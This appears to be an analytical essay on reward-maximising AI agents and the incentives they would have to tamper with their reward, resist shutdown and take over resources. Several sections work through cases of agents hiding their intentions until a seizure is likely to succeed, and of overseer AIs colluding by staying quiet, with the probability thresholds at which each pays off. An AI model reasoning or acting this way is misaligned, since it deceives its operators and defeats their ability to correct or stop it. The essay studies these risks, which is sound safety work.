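The reinforcement learning agent is also well placed to survive because it changes only the reward part of its observations, so it can still watch for threats. Ring and Orseau contrast it with an agent that tries to predict its own inputs. That agent can use the box to feed itself predictable inputs, but then it can't see whether something is about to rewrite its program. If it looks, it will make prediction errors.

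The equivalence also depends on the replacement program receiving no reward, which makes the two-program case an especially severe form of death. If the replacement still received 0.9 at every step, the original agent would lose only 0.1 per step by letting someone rewrite it. It might accept that risk if avoiding it meant giving up enough reward.

An agent that only wants to survive might not want to take over anything. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a fixed goal could look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They also argue that a survival agent would stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action deletes the agent's program for a step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, and so would not discover if it later became safe. The same objective could lead to extreme caution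 in one environment and conquest in another, depending on which offers the better chance of survival, so predicting conquest requires the premises about energy and winning.

### Behaving well until it is safe to tamper

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that tampering is the only rational strategy for an agent that seriously tries to maximise its reward. They compare the agent to a bear cub that a trainer teaches to do tricks by rewarding it with fish. Once the cub grows into an adult grizzly, it may realise that it can just take the fish.

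For an AI, the equivalent of the fish is a number in a computer's memory. If the AI could write that number itself, it could get the maximum reward at every timestep, even when it couldn't satisfy a request. Bengio and colleagues note that the AI would need to understand computing and machine learning well to be confident that such an untested plan would work.

It would also need electricity, replacement parts and operators who didn't turn it off. Bengio and colleagues argue that securing these could require control over much of human society and its economic infrastructure. They cite the 2022 argument for the claim that tampering is optimal. Their paper describes the consequences more fully, but it isn't independent confirmation of that claim, because Cohen is an author of both papers.

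On their account, if people would shut the agent down as soon as they noticed tampering, the agent should wait until it has a workable plan to take over. Until then, it would hide its intentions and try to acquire power. It might not care much about the reward it earned in the meantime, except as a way to avoid suspicion, because it would expect to get so much more after taking over.

If we let the probability of a successful seizure change over time, the standing example shows why an agent could benefit from waiting. Suppose γ = 0.99, the reward for ordinary work is 0.7 and the hazard is 0.001. An attempt would succeed with probability 0.2 now, but with probability 0.9 after 50 steps of ordinary work.

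- If the agent tries now, its expected return is 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- If it works for 50 steps and then tries, its expected return is about 79. Around 27 of this comes from the work and 52 from the attempt.

Waiting is also better than working for as long as the reward lasts, which is worth about 64. For 50 steps, this agent would behave exactly like one that was never going to tamper. Good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence about what such an agent will do when its opportunities improve, and equally weak evidence that it is waiting.

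But trying immediately is sometimes better than waiting. If the hazard were 0.05, there would be a good chance that the reward would stop before the 50 steps were up, so waiting would be worth about 15, while trying immediately would still be worth 20. An agent that expected its operators to retire it soon might therefore make an early attempt, even though it would probably fail. So if capable reward-maximising agents existed, we might expect some unsuccessful attempts from those with the least to lose by trying early.

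### When a maximiser would stop

The shortfall formula shows that the agent always has something left to gain, but not that it will always act to gain it. The agent might be satisfied with less than the maximum, or further protection might be risky or require a lot of resources.

Suppose the agent accepts any plan with an expected return within 1 of the best available. With γ = 0.99 and a best return of 100, an agent that already received 1 at every step could stop reducing the hazard once it was about 1 in 10,000 per step. Judging by his comet example on Hear This Idea, Cohen would reply that a reward maximiser doesn't ignore small gains. He is right about a strict maximiser, but the agent that stops has a different objective.

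Letting the agent accept any plan within 1 of the best expected return might not help much. An agent earning 0.7 per step with a hazard of 0.001 has an expected return of about 64. If it could seize its reward process with certainty, continuing to work would return about 36 less than the best plan, so it would still seize the process. The tolerance would only affect how thoroughly it guarded the process afterwards. Even then, the agent could stop adding safeguards but wouldn't have to, since a plan that uses all the energy on Earth could also be within 1 of the best.

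Whether real systems would act on such small differences is an empirical question. A planner has to estimate the effects of its actions, and a gain of 0.01 on a return of 100 could easily be smaller than the error in its estimates.

A strict maximiser might also stop adding defences because installing them is dangerous. Suppose a new defence would reduce the hazard to a tenth of its current level, but installing it has a probability q of ending the reward immediately. The agent should install it only if 1−q times the new expected return is greater than the current expected return. With γ = 0.99, the agent would accept a q of up to about 8 per cent to reduce the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001, but only about 0.09 per cent to reduce it from 0.00001 to 0.000001.

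Cohen made a similar point when a host asked why the agent wouldn't alter its own code. He said that once the agent is at least 1−10⁻¹⁰ sure of getting maximal reward forever, doing things that have never been done before becomes less attractive. If it took its computer apart, for example, it might break something.

This objection succeeds in the model. If every remaining defence is more dangerous than the hazard it would remove, the agent stops adding them, even though the shortfall isn't zero. The claim that it never stops holds only if some sufficiently safe improvement is always available. That seems plausible for measures far from the agent's own hardware, such as watching for comets, but it depends on engineering and physics. The objection offers limited reassurance, because the agent would already have made itself very secure by the time it stopped.

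The agent may stop reducing the hazard sooner if doing so means giving up reward. Suppose a strict maximiser with γ = 0.99 needs one timestep to improve its defences, and forgoes a reward of 1 during that step. If the hazard is 0.001, reducing it to 0.0001 is worth about 7.9, so the agent improves its defences. If the hazard is already 0.0001, even removing it completely is worth only about 0.97, so the agent takes the reward instead.

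The second premise, that using energy doesn't reduce reward, is therefore very important. It is most plausible after the agent has seized control of its reward, because the piece of paper can stay in front of the camera while the agent builds its defences. Before then, the agent might have to neglect its work to prepare, which would reduce its reward and perhaps attract attention. The calculation about waiting assumed that it could prepare without these drawbacks.

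Designers could penalise the agent for using energy by subtracting from its reward, which might work while the reward process was intact. But the subtraction would be part of that process, so an agent that took control of it could remove the penalty. To keep working after that, the penalty would have to affect the agent's decisions in some other way.

### Whether the agent could win

The third and fourth premises do not follow from the agent's objective. An agent might want to control the world's energy but be unable to. When a host pointed out that large groups of people had tried and failed to take over the world, Cohen agreed that it is very hard. But he thinks an agent with enough capability and a wide enough range of actions could probably do it.

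If an agent can't take over, the same objective leads to different behaviour. Cohen told Hear This Idea that such an agent will be shut off if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. For this reason, he doubted that the argument would apply to somewhat less advanced agents. An agent that knew its chances were poor would do its ordinary work, while one that overestimated them might still try to take over, and its operators could then stop it.

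Cohen finds the sixth assumption fairly obvious, and it is hard to dispute as stated because it applies only if winning is possible. But winning may not be possible, since even a better player can lose from a bad enough starting position. People currently control the power stations, the factories and the computers the agent runs on. Whether greater intelligence could overcome those advantages is an empirical question that depends partly on how much access people give the agent before they realise what it is doing.

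People might also use some AI systems to oversee others. Cohen argues that this would fail if the overseers also maximise reward. Suppose a very advanced agent offers to create a helper that will take over the world and give all the agents maximal reward forever, as long as the overseers stay quiet. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

One reason they might is that the offer might not be honest. In the running example, an overseer earning 0.7 per step with a hazard of 0.001 should accept only if it thinks there is more than about a 64 per cent chance that the plan will work and include its own reward. Cohen replies that the agents would lose little by sharing. Once they had control, a system for deflecting comets would protect everyone's reward, and neither of two equally capable agents would need to sacrifice much to avoid a dangerous conflict with the other. This is persuasive if both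 can easily get nearly everything they want, but less so if one agent expects to become strong enough to break the agreement, or if an overseer can earn more by reporting the offer.

Bengio and colleagues also consider collusion likely if AI systems can achieve their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, even if nobody programs them to collude. Advanced systems might cooperate more easily than people do because they could communicate quickly and might be able to inspect one another's workings. Bengio and colleagues do not treat this as settled, though, and call for more research on systems with different goals, including cases where some are on humanity's side.

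Cohen thinks the balance would be unstable if designers gave two systems directly opposed goals, so that one gained whenever the other lost. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of a hoop and hoping the balls always collide above it. If one player slips, the other scores. He expects the systems to influence the world mainly by persuading people, in which case one of them could lose its influence as soon as people stopped trusting it.

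Even an overseer that stayed loyal might be too slow. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that secretly prepares and releases a contagious, lethal virus. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but people would need months or years to test and manufacture it.

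## What happens when rewards have no upper limit

Suppose an agent's reward is the number its camera sees on a piece of paper. If the maximum reward is 1, the agent can do no better than keep a 1 in front of the camera. If the reward had no upper limit, the agent could always replace the paper with one showing a larger number. It would then have to choose between making its reward safer and making it larger, and making it larger would usually give it more expected reward.

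### How a return can grow without limit

A return can be unlimited because a single reward can be any size. It can also be unlimited when no reward exceeds 1, if the agent adds up rewards forever without discounting. A third way is for rewards to grow over time, so that each is finite but they eventually exceed any fixed limit.

A discount factor below 1 keeps the endless sum of small rewards finite. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls this a particularly elegant way to guarantee a limit, but adds that giving later rewards less weight is hard to justify in many realistic AI problems. One alternative is to compare policies by their long-run average reward and break ties by the total over some initial stretch.

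Discounting does not always help when rewards grow. Suppose an agent's reward at each step is the balance of an account that starts at 1 and earns interest. Each term of the return is then the previous term multiplied by γ and by the growth rate. With γ = 0.99:

| Growth per step | Each term is the previous one times | Return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0.99495 | about 198 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
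| 2% | 1.0098 | no finite sum |

If rewards grow by 2 per cent per step, later rewards count for more than earlier ones even after discounting, so the sum diverges. The sum stays finite only if growth is below about 1.01 per cent per step.

Unlimited rewards can sometimes be handled mathematically. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) describes a standard method that divides each reward by a weight so that the results stay within fixed limits. The method works only if the weights grow slowly enough for the discount factor to offset their growth. In the example, it can offset growth of 1 per cent but not 2 per cent. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a best policy exists even when rewards can be arbitrarily bad.

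Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming a limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 so that returns are finite and optimal policies exist. Any other fixed limits would also work. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change which policies are best if the interaction is certain to continue.

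### A button the agent never presses

Suppose a button gives a reward only once, and the reward is 1.02^t if the agent presses it at step t. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a plan to press at step t is worth 1.0098^t at the start. That is about 2.7 for step 100 and about 17,000 for step 1,000. Planning to press one step later is always worth 0.98 per cent more. An agent that keeps waiting for this reason never presses the button and receives nothing, the worst possible result.

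This problem has no optimal policy, since every plan to press is worse than a plan to press one step later. An agent that looks only 1,000 steps ahead has a best plan, which is to press at the last of those steps. But if it replans at every step and always looks 1,000 steps ahead, the last step keeps moving away and the agent never presses.

Capping the reward does not always produce an optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an undiscounted problem in which the agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t. The reward keeps rising but never reaches 1, so waiting one more step is always slightly better. Pressing at step 1,000 still earns 0.999, which is within 0.001 of anything the agent could achieve. No plan for the growing button comes this close to the best, because its values have no upper limit.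 Discounting also gives the capped problem an optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, the agent does best by pressing at step 10 or 11, which are equally good.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a generalised version of AIXI has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous. Roughly, this means that once a history is long enough, nothing that happens later can change its value much. Discounted rewards with a fixed maximum satisfy this condition. Both buttons violate it, because an agent that has waited a million steps can still press and collect a substantial reward, or wait forever and get nothing.

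### Why size matters more than probability

Now suppose that in the standing example a successful seizure pays M per step instead of 1, and ordinary work carries no hazard. Working forever is worth w/(1−γ), and trying to seize the reward process is worth pM/(1−γ). The agent should therefore make the attempt whenever

pM > w.

The discount factor cancels out. If M is 1, an agent that earns 0.7 for its work should try to control its reward only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. If it earns 1 for its work and the chance is one in a million, the attempt is worthwhile once M is above one million. If M has no upper limit, any chance above zero is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

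Operators can deter the agent by keeping p below w when the maximum reward is 1 and there is no hazard. But if rewards have no maximum, reducing p from one in a hundred to one in a million only means that the agent needs an M 10,000 times larger.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove a general version of this. They call a theory reckless if, for any guaranteed payoff and any positive probability, it ranks a gamble with that probability of some larger payoff above the guarantee. A theory that ranks options by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. A gamble that pays off with probability p has the higher expected value if its payoff is more than 1/p times as valuable as the guaranteed one.

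Doubling the reward M raises an attempt's expected return exactly as much as doubling its probability of success, p. But p can't go above 1, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success can at most double its expected return by improving its odds, while a larger M could multiply that return by any amount. If the reward is capped, only the probability can still improve after a seizure.

Cohen expected that an agent almost certain of maximal reward would avoid untried actions, but that caution disappears when reward has no upper limit. Suppose an agent in secure control of its reward can take a gamble that triples its reward with probability one half and otherwise ends it permanently. The gamble raises its expected return by about half, so the agent accepts, and the same reasoning applies after each win. After 20 gambles, its expected reward is about 3,300 times the original, but it has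 only about a one in a million chance of still receiving any. If it never stops gambling, its reward will eventually end with probability 1.

Such an agent would attempt a seizure at very low odds if it had to, but it might still wait for better ones. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 50 steps reduces the value of a seizure by about 40 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile if it would make success at least 1.7 times as likely.

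### When expected values stop working

So far, the agent has known p and M. An agent that has to learn about its environment must consider many hypotheses, some of which predict enormous rewards. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that if the range of hypotheses is broad enough, expected utility can no longer guide the agent's choices. The theorem has three main conditions:

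1. The agent gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and a computable rule sets a minimum for each of these probabilities.
2. The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives.
3. Its utility has no upper limit, and a program could find perceptions that guarantee more utility than any given number.

The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

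The proof works because short programs can describe very large numbers. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, 100 extra bits make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. But 100 bits are enough to write 10\*\*10\*\*100, which in a common programming language means 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. De Blanc builds a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Infinitely many of them each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't be finite.

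More experience does not solve the problem, because these environments agree with everything the agent has seen so far. The agent also cannot simply cancel them out when it compares two policies. The environments in the proof produce the same perceptions whatever the agent does, but the agent must also consider environments that produce the enormous utility only after one particular action, and others only after a different one. These contribute infinitely many large terms in favour of each action.

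Two years earlier, de Blanc proved a simpler version for an agent that evaluates a single choice (*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, 2007). In that setting, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc considers the condition about perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves. But the condition is natural for an agent that maximises the reward it receives, because the reward is one of its perceptions.

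Expected utility can diverge if the set of perceptions is infinite and utility is unbounded. Heinisch explains in *Universal agents and utility functions* that AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards are part of its perceptions, which come from a finite set, so there must be a largest reward.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

Expected values can also fail with just one coin. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if heads comes up on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payment (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected payment is infinite.

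Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a woman called Lin who values each extra dollar equally. For her, a ticket to play a game is worth more than any finite sum. But it can't be worth an infinite sum, because the game is certain to pay a finite one, so she would lose by swapping an infinite sum for the ticket. Heinisch had suggested handling infinite utilities with a larger number system, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the ticket has no correct fixed price, even with new kinds of numbers.

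Lin's preferences also lead her to waste money. She owns one ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate game. She spends $50 travelling to meet him, but before they trade she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have kept it whatever his ticket had won, so she could have predicted this before she left.

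Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in a blog post. It doesn't involve infinite utilities (EA Forum, *Pascal's mugging*). In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a huge reward later. Pascal's utility function is unbounded, and he considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000. If he gives the promise any fixed chance of being true, the mugger can offer enough happy days to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. If an agent's reward has no upper limit, someone could similarly offer it an enormous reward in exchange for a password.

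Pascal could reasonably become more suspicious as the promises grow, as Baumann discusses in *Counting on numbers* (2009). In the dialogue, Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting back 20,000. If the second chance is 1 in 200,000, both promises have an expected value of 0.1 livres, and the larger one is no more tempting. But under de Blanc's conditions, the agent can't be this suspicious of every hypothesis, because the lower bound on its probabilities falls too slowly.

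### What it costs to avoid the problem

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound utility, which guarantees that expected utilities are finite. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a drawback of this with a story about a devil who offers a dying person a series of trades. The person starts with a ticket for one more year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹. Someone with bounded utility eventually stops trading, but this means refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other way to avoid concluding that the final ticket is better than the first is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

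Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. An agent that treated chances below one in a million as zero would not pursue a smaller chance of seizing its reward, however large M was. But almost any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years, which consists of many slightly different lives that are each extremely unlikely. They suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each option, except to break ties, though they think this has implausible results too. An agent that ignored small risks one at a time could also make serious mistakes, since 100,000 independent risks of one in two million add up to about 5 per cent.

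Designers could instead restrict the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. De Blanc mentions leaving out some computable environments, but the agent could then never learn that it was in one of them. Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less probable the more influence it gives a single agent. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make an agent dismiss such hypotheses even when they were probable enough to take seriously.

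Some philosophers think we should accept the strange conclusions. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding them has serious drawbacks, such as making our choices depend on remote events we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Russell (2024), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, finds that general versions of some plausible principles count against recklessness, while restricted versions support it. He concludes that all the consistent views that emerge are very strange.

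*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) proposes that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results. But a program that ranks plans by expected return will keep ranking them that way unless its designers have given it another rule.

Much of this debate is about how to value things like extra lives, where setting a limit can seem callous. Designers who choose a reward scale don't have to settle that question, because they can cap a robot's reward without claiming that the good it might do is limited.

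### Number formats and reward clipping

A computer can't store an arbitrarily large number in a fixed amount of memory. The common 64-bit floating-point format goes up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. This is technically a cap on reward, but it provides almost no protection. If an agent ordinarily gets a reward of 1, trying to seize the maximum would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, makes the general point that a very high limit on utility can still lead to seemingly fanatical choices.

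Very large numbers also cause calculation errors. Above about 9 × 10¹⁵, the 64-bit floating-point format can no longer represent every whole number, so adding a reward of 1 may leave the total unchanged. An agent comparing plans with huge returns could therefore ignore the rewards from its ordinary work. A calculation that exceeds the format's maximum usually returns a special value for infinity. If a planner assigned this value to a successful seizure of its reward, every plan with any chance of success would have the same infinite expected return, and the planner would have no reason to prefer a plan likely to succeed over one that would almost certainly fail.

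An agent's running total of reward can exceed its limit without any tampering. MathWorks' *The RL agent's cumulative reward keeps overflowing* suggests ways for a user to prevent this, such as increasing the maximum value of the component that stores the total.

Developers can set a much lower limit by clipping rewards, for example by counting any reward above 1 as 1. When DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games in 2013, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, because the games used very different scoring scales. This makes M equal to 1, but it also prevents the agent from distinguishing a small success from a large one.

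Clipping works against tampering only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that took control of the reward process could remove a clip applied there, just as it could remove a penalty for using energy. If the planner itself counts every predicted reward above 1 as 1, the agent gains nothing by writing a number larger than 1.

### Whether a larger register means more reward

In online discussions of wireheading, some people have suggested that an agent with unbounded reward would use all available matter and energy to store the largest possible number. Others have asked whether an agent would be satisfied once its reward reached the largest number its existing number format allowed.

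Suppose the reward register has eight bits, so it can store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding a ninth bit would raise the maximum to 511. An agent that maximises the number stored in the original eight bits gains nothing from the ninth, so it has the same incentives as any other agent with a capped reward. But an agent that maximises whatever number the reward process stores has a reason to keep adding bits.

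An agent that learned from experience might consider both possibilities, because both fit every reward it received while the register had eight bits. But adding a bit might not reveal which is right. If the code still reads only eight bits of the register, the agent can't receive more than 255. It would have to change that code too, and perhaps its own planner. It would use its current planner to decide whether to make these changes, and if that planner counts every reward above 255 as 255, the agent would see no benefit in them.

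If larger numbers do count, each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. Ignoring any delay, the agent would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of losing all its reward to gain one more bit, however many it already had. This supports the prediction that it would want ever more memory, but only if the register has to use ordinary binary. An agent that could change how its reading code interprets the register might read the same eight bits as an exponent of ten, raising the maximum to 10²⁵⁵ without using more memory. It could always choose another rule that gave a larger number, so there would be no best one. We can't tell from expected return alone when such an agent would stop looking for a better rule, or whether it would ever use one.

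## What a cap on reward changes

A fixed maximum stops an agent from always wanting a larger reward, but the agent usually receives less than the maximum for its work. If it receives 0.7 per step for working and would receive 1 per step after successfully seizing control of its reward, it can still gain 0.3 per step by seizing control.

### What the cap applies to

The standing example caps the reward at 1 per step. This limits the return to 100 when γ = 0.99, but without discounting the return has no limit.

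Designers could instead cap the return itself, for example by counting only the first 40 units. With γ = 0.99 and no hazard, an agent that earns 0.5 per step for its work reaches 40 after about 160 steps, or after about 50 if it seizes its reward process. Both plans end with 40, so the agent has no preference between them. It also has no reason to keep working once it has reached 40. Because the agent is only indifferent to tampering, not averse to it, something as arbitrary as the order in which a planner lists its options could determine whether it tampers.

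Another possibility is bounded utility. The agent values its return G by a function that levels off, such as 1 − exp(−G/10), and maximises the expected value of that function. Each extra unit of return is then worth less than the one before, and no return is worth more than 1.

| What the designers cap | Value of working (w = 0.5) | Value of a certain seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward, at 1 | 50 | 100 |
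| The return, at 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Utility, using 1 − exp(−G/10) | 0.9933 | 0.99995 |

### Why a lower cap is not necessarily safer

If designers lower a reward cap from 1 to 0.001 by dividing every reward by 1,000, an agent that maximises expected return still ranks its plans in the same order, so it has no less reason to tamper. Its incentive to tamper depends on how close its ordinary reward comes to the cap.

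With no hazard, an agent should attempt a seizure only if pM > w, where M is the reward per step after a success. If the cap holds M at 1, the condition is simply

p > w.

The discount factor makes no difference, even when γ = 0. Waiting doesn't help, because p never changes. If p is above w, each step of delay loses p − w in expectation, and if p is below w, the agent should never try.

Designers can make tampering less attractive by lowering the cap while leaving ordinary reward unchanged, or by raising ordinary reward towards the cap. Raising it takes no extra resources, since reward is only a number. If the cap is 1, an agent that ordinarily earns 0.5 should try tampering if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, while one that earns 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent.

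Generous rewards are less informative. If the cap is 1 and even poor work receives 0.9, the rewards for poor and excellent work can differ by at most 0.1. A perfect planner would still aim for the higher reward, but a learning algorithm working from noisy estimates could miss the difference.

The condition also depends on what happens after a failure. In the standing example, a failed attempt ends the agent's reward permanently. If the operators instead repaired the damage and let the agent return to work, it would lose only one step's reward for each failure. With w = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the agent should attempt to tamper whenever its chance of success is above about 1 per cent. So a high reward for working deters tampering only if the agent expects to lose its future reward when it is caught.

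### Utility that levels off

Bounded utility seems to deter tampering much more strongly. With w = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and no hazard, the agent's work gives it a certain return of 50, which has a utility of 1 − exp(−5), or 0.9933. A successful seizure would give it 100, which would raise its utility by less than 0.007, to 0.99995. A failure would give it nothing. An immediate attempt is worth making only if p × 0.99995 is greater than 0.9933, so the required probability of success, p, rises from 0.5 to about 0.993.

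Here the scale of the rewards does matter. If the designers divided every reward by 10 and kept the same utility function, the agent would choose between returns of 5 and 10. Neither is close to the level where the function flattens, so the required probability would fall to about 0.62.

A further problem arises if the utility function applies to the whole return, including rewards the agent has already collected. Suppose p is 0.9. Trying immediately has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.993 for working forever, so the agent starts by working. After 150 steps it has collected a return of about 39, which guarantees it a utility of 0.98 whatever happens next. Because it now has little to lose, its best plan is to make the attempt at about this point, which gives the whole plan an expected utility of 0.996. A patient enough agent would eventually attempt a seizure at any p above 0.5,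 the same threshold as before.

Designers could avoid this by reapplying the utility function at each step, to future rewards only. The agent would then always plan to work for another 150 steps before trying, so it would never try, much like the agent that never presses its growing button. The procrastination is useful here, but it would be a strange thing to rely on.

### Protecting good pay

An agent that already earns the maximum reward of 1 per timestep can still gain by removing a hazard that could end that reward. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.001 per timestep, its work has an expected discounted value of 91 out of a possible 100, so it should try to seize control of its reward if its chance of success is above 91 per cent.

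Bounded utility doesn't remove this motive. Here are the probabilities of success needed to justify an immediate attempt, compared with working for as long as the reward lasts, when w = 0.5 and γ = 0.99:

| Hazard per step | Agent that maximises expected return | Agent with bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| 0.001 | 0.455 | 0.969 |
| 0.01 | 0.251 | 0.805 |

The bounded agent is cautious because a very low return would be much worse for it than a good one. A failed seizure could leave it with a very low return, but so could an early shutdown. Its caution therefore discourages a seizure when the hazard of shutdown is low, but gives it more reason to attempt one as the hazard rises. It would prefer a safer form of protection if it could find one, and most of the defences Cohen has in mind, such as watching for comets, are less risky than trying to seize the reward process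 directly.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same number to every reward an agent gets while running can change its choices if someone can shut the agent down, because the reward after shutdown stays at 0.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that the range of possible rewards can determine whether an idealised agent, one that knows exactly how its environment behaves, avoids death or seeks it. They define death as receiving no more observations or rewards, and show that a reward maximiser treats it exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. If rewards are never negative and some available action leads to a positive return, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it.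 If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

The zero point also affects tampering. Suppose ordinary work pays 0.7, there is no hazard, and a failed attempt still leads to 0 forever. The designers then add a constant to the rewards for working and for a successful seizure:

| Added to each reward | Work pays | A seized process pays | Chance of success that justifies an attempt |
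|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.3 | 0 | Any, including none |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Above 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | Above 0.7 |
| +9 | 9.7 | 10 | Above 0.97 |

In the first row, the agent would rather fail than work. Getting caught is no longer a punishment, because the operators would then give it what it wants.

A large bonus for every step has the opposite effect. It makes the agent reluctant to gamble, but it also makes survival worth more compared with doing the work well. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.001, removing the hazard is worth about 6 units of reward to the agent without the bonus and about 87 with it. The difference in reward between the best and worst work is still at most 1 per step. A designer who adds this bonus to discourage tampering may therefore get an agent that neglects its task to guard its power supply.

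Designers can avoid relying on an accidental zero point by adding an explicit shutdown state and choosing its reward. Martin and colleagues consider using the zero point deliberately, as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself, and might do so once it was capable enough but before it became a threat. They call the idea tentative and acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

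They also find that a learning agent can be badly wrong about the hazard. AIXI never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows eventually goes to zero, whatever the true chance. An agent that estimated its hazard this way would gradually lose its reason to guard against the hazard, though it could still believe that untried actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

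### A proof that assumes a larger reward

A proposition in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) might seem to show that a cap on reward can't help. It concerns corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. For example, a corrigible agent must not resist shutdown or cause its own shutdown, and it should otherwise pursue its assigned goal.

The proposition concerns environments with three special features:

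- a shutdown action that leads to a reward of 0 forever;
- a tampering action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the largest genuine reward;
- catastrophic states that people would want to avoid but that give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot meet all the conditions of corrigibility across these environments. One step in the argument is that tampering gives a return of r̄/(1−γ), which no sequence of genuine rewards can match because r̄ is larger than any genuine reward.

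The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about r̄. If the largest genuine reward is 1, the proposition requires a tampered reward above 2, so it doesn't apply to a cap that still holds after the agent has tampered, which would limit r̄ to at most 1. Under such a cap, an agent that earns 0.7 would still tamper if success were certain, as the proposition assumes, but an agent that already earned 1 at every step would have nothing to gain. If the attempt can fail, the choice again depends on how p compares with w.

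The assumption is realistic for some systems. If genuine rewards happen to stay below 1 but the register can hold much larger numbers, an agent able to write to the register could easily more than double its best reward. The proposition is a good argument against relying on the size of ordinary rewards as a cap, but it doesn't show that a limit inside the planner would fail.

The step about catastrophes has a similar weakness. It adds a state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, with a reward of r̄/2, again more than any genuine reward. An agent that could also tamper would have no reason to go there, since tampering gives a reward of r̄.

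The step about shutdown doesn't need such a large reward, but it depends on the zero point. An agent that expects a positive return from continuing will resist a shutdown worth 0. If the designers made all rewards negative, the agent would try to shut itself down instead, which corrigibility also rules out.

A cap has a different use in Nayebi's own design, which replaces the single reward with five separate scores. One rewards the agent for waiting for human approval, and the lowest-priority one measures how well it does its task. The design multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Because the task score can't exceed a fixed limit, the designers can choose weights so that no amount of success at the task makes up for ignoring a human. Without that limit, a large enough success could outweigh any fixed penalty. The guarantee still depends on measuring the other scores accurately,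 and Nayebi accepts that reward hacking then becomes a problem of measurement quality.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Some researchers want to give AI systems goals that can be satisfied completely. The usual model is homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature, water and food within a healthy range. Levels above or below this range are harmful.

The forum post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* suggests penalising an agent by the square of its distance from each target. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. With 5 of each, its penalty is 25 + 25 = 50. With 10 of food and no water, the penalty is 100, and eating another 10 units of food raises it to 200. An agent that added up food and water would rate the first two situations equally and prefer the third.

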